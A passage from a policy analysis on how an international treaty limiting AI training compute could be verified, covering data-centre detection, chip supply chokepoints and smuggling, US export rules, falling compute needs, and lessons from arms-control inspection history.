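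Most of the missing computing power may not be secret. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites and those that opened in 2024 or later, and most of its entries are in the United States. It warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. A treaty organisation could require their owners to declare them, and would then have to search only for the undeclared ones.

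Weijers, Veld and Baker collected data on 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. The American government could seek records from these companies even when the data centre is in another country. China would have to get the same information from Washington or the host governments, so it has more reason to want a shared register.

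### How large a site does a training run need?

Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and running time gives the maximum compute. The actual figure also depends on utilisation, the share of their top speed that chips achieve in practice. Utilisation is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak 10¹⁵ operations per second completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ floating-point operations in that time needs about 32,000 chips. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, mainly for the rest of the servers and for cooling. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site would draw about 45 megawatts.

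A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs a hundredth of this, about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt. Existing laws and proposed treaties set limits at very different points on this scale.

| Training compute | Rule that starts there | H100s for a 90-day run | Power | Do satellite images show the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Inspectors' approval, in the draft treaty | 3 | 4.5 kilowatts | No |
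| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, in the draft treaty | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | No |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties in the EU; ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety duties in California | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | Usually |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban proposed by Miotti and colleagues | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | Almost always |

The last column is based on fairly little evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. They concede that one analysis cannot establish how small a site anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The true detection limit could be lower than 10 megawatts, but it is unlikely to be as low as half a megawatt.

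Ten megawatts can power about 7,000 H100s, which could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Outsiders could therefore usually find the sites of training runs well above that level, but would often miss the sites of runs well below it. Whether outsiders can see the AI development that a treaty restricts depends on its compute threshold. Satellites could provide much of the evidence for a treaty that restricted only the very largest runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban starting at 10²⁴ FLOP, where satellites are of little use, so it has to rely on registers, inspectors and informants.

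A limit on computing speed is easier to link to a particular building than a limit on total compute. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues would ban both runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and computing clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations per second. Ten thousand H100s reach that speed and need about 14 megawatts. At 40 per cent utilisation they would take eight years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so the speed limit is much stricter. To enforce it, inspectors would have to look for sites slightly larger than the smallest that satellites reliably show.

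More efficient chips will change these figures. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), chips' computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continues for three years, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that now needs 45 megawatts will need about 11.

### Where the leading models fall

Leading developers now rarely publish their training compute. Outsiders estimate that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. On the same assumptions, a 90-day run of that size needs 160,000 H100s and 225 megawatts of power, far above the level at which satellites become useful.

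The largest sites have since grown well beyond this. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site has computing power equivalent to about 1.02 million H100s. If OpenAI used the whole site for one training run, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days and 3 × 10²⁷ in 90 days. Other governments can learn that the site exists without spying.

Some very capable models took much less computation to train. According to the paper proposing the draft treaty, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that attracted worldwide attention in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took 5 × 10²⁴. Training either one over 90 days would require fewer than 2,000 H100s and about two megawatts of power. A treaty that covered only the next record-breaking model would therefore need to monitor some of the most conspicuous industrial sites in the world, but one that also covered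 models like these would have to find buildings that satellite images often miss.

### The chances of finding an undeclared site

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state did try, outsiders could not rule out an undeclared site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. They think a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. They expect that a more thorough search of the records would leave up to roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

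Other estimates are more optimistic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a detailed plan for an American-Chinese agreement under which each country's auditors would monitor the other's chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

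The group has also estimated how much of the world's AI computing power China could keep back before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. If China began preparing a year before the agreement, the estimate is between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent, with 80 per cent confidence, according to a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The project's own researchers had different intuitions about this part of the plan and still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

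Even these small percentages represent many chips. If the 20.2 million chips in the earlier count were all H100s, 0.1 per cent would be about 20,000 chips and 1.4 per cent about 280,000. In 90 days they could perform roughly 6 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁶ operations respectively. Even the lower figure is sixty times the draft treaty's limit. Inspectors could therefore find 99 per cent of the world's chips and still miss enough for a serious violation of the strictest proposals.

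The AI Futures Project instead asks whether a secret project could overtake the declared ones, which would have far more chips and would keep advancing under supervision. It calculates that a country with 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors. This is a reasonable defence of an agreement that slows AI down while letting the declared projects stay ahead, but a much weaker defence of a complete halt, because a hidden project could catch up with competitors that had stopped.

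### What a data centre is computing

Outsiders cannot tell from any of these signals what a data centre is computing, and often they do not know who is using it. Epoch AI notes that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from Oracle, Amazon and others, and that the arrangement for a particular site is often secret.

Outside evidence can still show that a declaration is implausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company claiming to have spent a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations. It also recommends combining inspections of suspect sites with satellite images, news reports and suppliers' documents, each of which can indicate where inspectors should go.

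Inspectors who got inside a data center would find rows of identical machines. To learn what those machines had been doing, they would need the operator's records or measurements from the equipment.

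## How long will the chokepoints last, and how much do they control?

Finding data centres and counting chips helps a treaty only while few companies can make the chips and dangerous models require large numbers of them. Either condition could fail without the other. China could build its own complete supply chain while training stayed expensive, or training could become cheap while TSMC still made nearly every chip. Horowitz and Kahn, who doubt that AI has any input governments can withhold, expected both conditions to weaken. As of late 2026, the concentration of supply has held up much better than the link between compute and what models can do.

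### Who makes the chips

ASML still makes every extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, and TSMC still makes most of the processors that depend on them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer yet produced this memory in volume.

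Competition has grown more in chip design than in the other steps. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, or a little under 6 million H100s a quarter. Google designs its own chips with Broadcom, another American company. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of these chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. A treaty could therefore no longer control the supply of AI chips through NVIDIA alone. But TSMC manufactures Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, so competition among designers has not loosened the chokepoint in manufacturing.

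| Step | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100 per cent | No machine in production |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC, around 90 per cent (2025 estimate) | SMIC, with about half the transistor density of TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, nearly all | CXMT and others, not yet in volume |
| AI chip design | NVIDIA, 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026; Google, 2 million in one quarter | Huawei, 0.9 million H100-equivalents in 2026 |
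| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71 per cent at the end of 2025 | About 10 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts the American share of that compute at 72 per cent. Ownership has become more concentrated as the total has grown, since the five largest owners held only 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024. This concentration makes a register easier to start, because five American companies could account for most of the entries.

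### How far behind China is

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, expects $12 billion in revenue from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will rise from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million. In September the company brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, but admitted that it could not make enough to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

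Most of those chips are weak by NVIDIA's standards. The most powerful, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations per second as the H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of NVIDIA's, or 6 per cent at the extremes of its estimate. About a third of the chips also depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or got from smugglers, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

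Chinese memory production should grow quickly, but this may not narrow the gap. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, NVIDIA's computation per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce around 1 per cent as much computing power as NVIDIA if it used only Chinese memory. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese lithography machines for the finest circuits until after 2030.

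The consultancy Futurum is more optimistic about China. In *Escape Velocity*, it expects Chinese AI processors to stop depending on foreign supply in 2027 or 2028. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a country can become self-sufficient in chips that are several years out of date. Self-sufficiency matters more for a treaty than parity does, because a threat to stop selling China better chips is much weaker once it can make enough adequate ones.

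Even a small share of the market can amount to a lot of compute. One per cent of NVIDIA's 2026 output would be 230,000 H100-equivalents. A single developer running all of them at 40 per cent of their top speed could complete about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is more than outside estimates of the compute used to train Grok 4. In practice Huawei's customers would divide the chips among themselves, and Huawei's software is less mature than NVIDIA's. Still, it looks as if the chokepoint can keep China from leading in compute for the rest of the decade but falls far short of keeping it below the limits in the strictest treaty proposals.

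### What the American rules cover now

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Its policy has since changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would also have covered some model weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

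In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export agency, loosened the controls on China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips. Exporters must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, that an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips, and that shipments to China will not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The H200 was no longer NVIDIA's best chip, but according to the think tank IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips of its generation in December 2025.

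In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire opposed allowing H200 sales to China because Huawei could not catch up with NVIDIA without help. Allowing the sales has mattered less than he feared, at least at first. Tom's Hardware reported that shipments had stalled amid regulatory uncertainty while Beijing promoted Chinese chips.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and closes a gap in the earlier ones, which restricted chip shipments to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry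 and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 H100s, which could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. American law therefore already has a threshold close to the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, although it restricts which customers a data centre may serve and does not limit their training runs.

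Officials fear that chips will be passed on to China, so the November rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights. The American government has therefore extended its control over hardware while giving up its broadest attempt to control exports of trained models.

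A treaty could not safely depend on controls like these, because one government operates them and has tightened, suspended, loosened and tightened them again within two years. A treaty would at least make it harder for that government to trade the controls away in an unrelated dispute.

### How many chips get through

Published estimates of chip smuggling to China vary widely. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At that median, smuggling would have supplied a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the median mentioned earlier, 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, while an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000. Epoch AI has since found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion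 of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling supplied roughly a third of China's AI compute. At the top of its range, smuggling would have supplied most of it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total at 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including its estimated use of Western cloud services.

Evasion under a treaty could be higher or lower than these figures. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so sellers there run little risk. If China joined a treaty, its police would have to pursue them. But if the Chinese government itself wanted a secret stock, smugglers would have a better customer than they have now.

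### Reaching orbit became cheaper too

The older treaty domains also became easier to enter. About ten countries, including Iran and North Korea, can now launch satellites on their own rockets, up from three in January 1967. SpaceX carries out roughly half of the world's orbital launches, and another company, Rocket Lab, has been launching to orbit from New Zealand since 2018. In Antarctica, the number of governments with a vote has grown from 12 to 29.

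The treaties survived the arrival of newcomers because none of them relied on keeping newcomers out. New Zealand passed a licensing law in 2017 that lets it supervise launch companies, as the Outer Space Treaty requires. A new space power would also gain as little from a military base on the Moon as the older powers would have. Limits on compute, however, do rely on keeping newcomers out, and newcomers to AI want that compute.

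Access to space also widened slowly, with the number of countries able to reach orbit roughly tripling in almost sixty years. By contrast, the compute needed for a given result in AI falls to a third of its previous level every year, by several estimates.

### The falling price of a given result

Better algorithms and training data let a developer reach the same level of ability with less compute. Researchers usually call this algorithmic efficiency, although data may account for much of it. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶/3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, after four years. A 90-day training run would then need about 400 H100s, at a site satellites would probably miss, instead of 32,000 at a site they usually reveal.

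Many estimates from 2025 suggest that AI of a given ability becomes about three times cheaper each year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives a threefold rate for the cost of developing models, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the same rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about three, but for the cost of running open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with two others, and all three imply that the compute needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months.

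Newer estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls are much further apart. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds that it falls by a factor of only 1.6 a year when the training data and model size stay the same. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is a factor of ten a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty, suggests in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the factor might be 60. MIRI's estimate tracks the model that reached each level of a test index with the least training compute.

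| Fall per year | What the estimate covers | Need after four years, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for the need to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | New algorithms only, with data and model size fixed | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.8 years |
| 3 times | Cost of developing a model of given ability | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | All training, including better data | 10²² | 2 years |
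| 60 times | Cheapest model yet to reach a given score | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 13 months |

Extended over four years, the highest rate implausibly implies that a single H100 could do in under six hours what had taken 32,000 of them three months. Even a tenfold yearly gain looks doubtful over a longer period. Epoch AI points out that it implies a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not that different. Ho also warns that developers rarely publish their training compute, that models can do better on tests than in real work, and that none of the estimates he reviewed, which ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, fully captures improvements made after the main training run.

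For a treaty, the rates for catching up matter more than Gundlach's, because someone who wants to break a limit can use the best data and methods that others have published without discovering anything new. If the compute needed for a given result fell tenfold each year, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²² four years later. The draft treaty does not restrict training below that level.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

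Limits on large training runs might slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, because some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the combined gain from this and other improvements would exceed 20,000-fold.

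Most of that gain came from the switch to the transformer and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data, and both changes help more at larger scale. Much of the seemingly steady progress may therefore come from applying a few old inventions in ever larger training runs. If so, a developer confined to small runs would benefit much less from them, and researchers who could experiment only on a small scale might not notice the next such idea.

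This is good news for supporters of compute limits, but the evidence is thin. The largest experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The paper also doesn't account for improvements in data. Ho notes that models improved during the year before he wrote although training compute grew little, and he thinks data explains this better than scale does. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by working longer on the later stages of training a smaller model.

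A treaty would probably slow the fall without stopping it. If so, projections based on recent years, when the largest training runs kept growing, may overstate how quickly a limit would lose its effect.

### Open weights and borrowed answers

People who want a capable model often don't need to train one, because Chinese developers have released the weights of models close to the best American ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* observes that these were approaching American models only months old. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, matched the performance of o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. In late 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused as well but nobody restrained other countries,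 the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are still Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. This lag compares public releases, so it understates the real gap whenever a company keeps its strongest model for itself. But after a company first sells a new ability, a government has only about that long to restrict it. Each month of negotiation also adds to the number of released models that a treaty could not recall.

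Followers keep up partly by training their models on another model's answers, which is known as distillation. A smaller "student" model learns to reproduce what a larger "teacher" writes, so its developer can skip much of the work that went into the teacher. In an early example that Ho cites, a student called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute.

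Distillation is also how the developer in Leicht's example gets round a limit on training. Suppose the trillion-weight model, which took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, writes 100 billion tokens of worked solutions. This takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, all of it inference. Training a student with 100 billion weights on those solutions takes another 6 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of what the teacher's training took. This alone would not make the student as good as the teacher, and the student would probably start from an existing model, but the limit would cover less than a quarter of the compute used to improve it.

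Companies can refuse to let competitors collect a model's answers in bulk to train their own models, but they have to recognise those competitors among millions of ordinary customers, and they cannot refuse anyone once they have published the model's weights.

### When running the model matters more than training it

A growing part of what AI can do depends on compute used after training. Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and Epoch AI found that on some tests this was as big an improvement as the transformer had been. If the trillion-weight model generates 100,000 tokens to complete a task, it uses 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much as for the thousand-token answer in the earlier example. After 300 million such tasks, inference has used as much compute as training did. A company running thousands of agents continuously can reach that total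 quickly.

Counting operations per second also becomes less informative. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The difference reflects better memory and faster connections between chips, which a limit set in FLOP does not account for.

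This makes the chokepoint weaker for running AI than for training it. The version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with the faster memory does half as many operations per second as NVIDIA's H100 but reads memory about as fast. If it costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides as much memory speed per dollar as NVIDIA's B300, which is much newer than the H100. A Chinese company short of chips to train its next model may therefore be better placed to run its last one or a rival's open-weight model.

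### What supporters of compute limits reply

Their first reply is that the most capable models still need the most compute, because efficiency gains help the leaders too. If one developer has a hundred times as much compute as another, and every result comes to need only a third as much, the first can still do a hundred times as much as the second. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and companies would be unlikely to pay for that if they could do as well without it. So whoever controls the largest clusters has considerable control over who reaches a new level of ability first.

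How much limits on compute help depends on the danger. Some dangers are relative, such as one country's AI outclassing another's in war, and limiting a rival's compute helps with those. Others begin at a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon will be no less dangerous in three years, even though better models will exist, and many more people will be able to afford to train one by then. Limits on compute can only delay this second kind of danger.

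Supporters also point out that a threshold can move. The draft treaty allows its limits to be changed after it takes effect, and Sastry and colleagues advise governments to review the list of controlled technology periodically. To keep the same abilities out of reach while the computing they require falls threefold a year, the parties would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. The 320 H100s needed for a 90-day run at the original limit cost around $10 million at 2025 prices, while the four needed at the new limit cost about $125,000. Inspectors would have to supervise thousands of small laboratories and companies that nobody had thought worth watching when the treaty began. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from such controls, so if the parties followed that advice, they would at some point have to stop lowering the threshold.

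The best reply is that delay is valuable even if control does not last. Even Horowitz and Kahn agree, in their AI Frontiers article, that export controls give a country a window before its competitors catch up, though they add that it then has to decide how to use the time. A hundredfold gap in compute gives a country about four years if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and two years if it falls tenfold. That could be enough time to repair software that AI can break into, or to negotiate and test a system of inspection. It would probably not be enough to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades according to the draft treaty.

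### Which predictions have come true

Horowitz and Kahn were right that the controls would leak. The American government in effect admitted this when it wrote the November rule to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they could not import and to stop third countries from passing chips on.

They were also right that better methods would reduce the compute needed for a given result. DeepSeek had already shown this with V3, which outperformed every other open model of its time using a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3. The rate of this reduction is still in dispute.

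The prediction that Chinese companies would in time match the leading suppliers, which came with no date, has not come true yet. Chinese firms have gained customers at home. Before the export controls, NVIDIA supplied 90 per cent of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate, and analysts in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* think Chinese chips will take the share NVIDIA once had. But this shift is due more to politics in Washington and Beijing than to Chinese chips matching NVIDIA's in quality. Huawei's new data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

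Horowitz and Kahn also suggested that good open-weight models might give states far less reason to stockpile controlled chips. So far there is little sign of this. Anyone can download a model for free, but serving it to millions of people takes many chips, and Huawei cannot make enough of them even for customers who have Chinese open-weight models to run.

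## Can inspectors tell forbidden AI work from permitted work without learning secrets?

A government can count its rival's chips without knowing what they are being used for. An inspector inside the data centre could find out, but might also learn who the company's customers are and how it trains its models, and perhaps obtain their weights. A treaty needs to give inspectors enough access to catch a violation, but not so much that the host refuses to admit them.

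Governments have faced this problem with many older technologies, since nearly all have both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone does not make a technology impossible to control. They attribute much of the difference between success and failure in arms control to two properties of the technology, distinguishability and integration.

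### Detection and disclosure

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, are built differently, and are deployed and operated differently, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish on all four counts, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations is hard to distinguish because it can also enrich uranium for a bomb. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more a government has to see, through spies or inspectors, before it can be sure that its rival is complying.

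Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper, and it makes letting inspectors in riskier. Inspectors who come to check one type of drone may discover weak points in other drones built from similar parts, or notice whatever else is at the base. In a civilian drone factory, they could learn trade secrets and how much military equipment the country could make in a war. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about tanks or warships.

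The theory makes a different prediction for each of the four combinations.

| Can observers tell the uses apart? | Is the technology widely used? | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Few obstacles to agreement | Long-range missiles from 1970: the superpowers agreed on limits |
| No | No | Agreement possible, with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology: inspectors check civilian plants |
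| Yes | Yes | Agreement possible, with little or no inspection | Warships between the world wars: spies could count battleships |
| No | Yes | Failure, in a "dead zone" for agreements | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970: three rounds of talks failed |

### Why an honest state may refuse inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Vaynman (2019) had earlier examined why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and limits could save them money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections. But inspectors may also see things that would help their own government in a war.

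Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat secretly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. The bracket is the chance that the cheating becomes known. S is the two states' combined savings from the agreement, and the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off a successful cheat is than one who gets caught, and k is the cost of the programme.

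Suppose success is worth five times the savings and the programme costs almost nothing. If the programme has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the watching state needs at least a 21 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to 44 per cent. Anything that lets a cheat succeed sooner, such as cheaper AI training, therefore requires closer monitoring.

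A state can also safely show only so much. The more the monitoring state sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot reach an agreement, even one that would benefit both.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors who wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces or examine the security office that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to examine that office, which was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But Saddam had good reason to keep them out, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons,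 and the United States invaded in 2003. Similarly, an AI developer's refusal to open its data centre would not prove that it was training a forbidden model.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in the dispute with Iraq and in the talks held between the world wars and during the Cold War. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

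### The record of 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or to carry one, 24 in all. Five, including rockets and drones, changed category over time, which makes 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

The dead zone contains five episodes: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biological weapons since 1953. Only the last produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. By contrast, all sixteen episodes with widely used but easily recognised technologies produced some limit, although in three the victors of a war imposed it on the losers. Governments mostly kept inspectors away from these technologies or restricted what they could see. After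 the Korean War, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

Most of the exceptions are technologies that few people used but whose military and civilian uses observers could not easily tell apart. Under Vaynman and Volpe's theory, agreement should be possible in such cases, yet states agreed on no limits for early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe count both as neutral because governments had other reasons not to want limits. Chemical weapons are a mixed case, since armies use them for few purposes but the chemical industry is widespread. Companies pressed for inspection rules that would protect their trade secrets, and the treaty still provided for inspections. Wide civilian use alone therefore does not rule out inspection.

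The totals overstate the evidence for the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support but record no attempt to negotiate limits on them, so the prediction of failure rests on about four episodes. They also scored the cases themselves, though they published their criteria.

Vaynman and Volpe's 24 technologies exclude those that only make other weapons work better, such as electricity or microprocessors. They describe AI as "an enabling technology for numerous other capabilities", so much of it would probably fall outside their test. They argue that including such technologies would have strengthened the pattern, but they concede that states had little to gain from limiting them. Governments may have much more to gain from limiting AI.

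They nevertheless expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because a military system will look like a civilian one until somebody examines its inner workings, and no state will allow that when its economy and armed forces use the same methods. They suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than what they possess, but acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage is done. Responding afterwards may be tolerable when a drone crosses a border, but it would be useless against an AI system that had permanently escaped human control.

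A compromise is to inspect only the part of a system where a forbidden act would occur. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes "verification zones", such as the subsystem that fires a weapon. Inspectors would check that AI could not control that subsystem. This suits a promise to keep humans in charge of particular weapons, but does not help with a limit on training. Even for weapons, governments would be very reluctant to show a rival the controls of a nuclear missile.

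### What happened in space

Space technology started out in the easiest category. When the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in 1967, satellites had few uses, and American intelligence agencies were confident that they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. According to a 1966 report, a programme to put bombs in orbit would be "extremely difficult to conceal". The United States could therefore accept a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit without a right to inspect satellites.

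This changed during the 1970s, as satellites took over navigation, targeting and commercial communications, and spacecraft became able to approach and dock with one another. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, because so many systems had some anti-satellite ability, and that inspections might disclose too much about American systems. Talks failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89.

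Vaynman and Volpe dispute the usual explanation that talks on anti-satellite weapons failed because of bad relations between the superpowers. They point out that the first talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same governments signed an agreement on long-range missiles in June of that year. But verification was probably not the only obstacle. The United States also wanted its own anti-satellite weapon, and in 1985 it destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile.

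This history is awkward for people who want to model AI governance on space. Space already had a treaty in force, agreed principles and no territorial claims, which is everything the model is supposed to offer, but none of this helped negotiators tell a repair craft from a weapon. The 1967 ban had avoided this problem by covering only things that observers could easily recognise.

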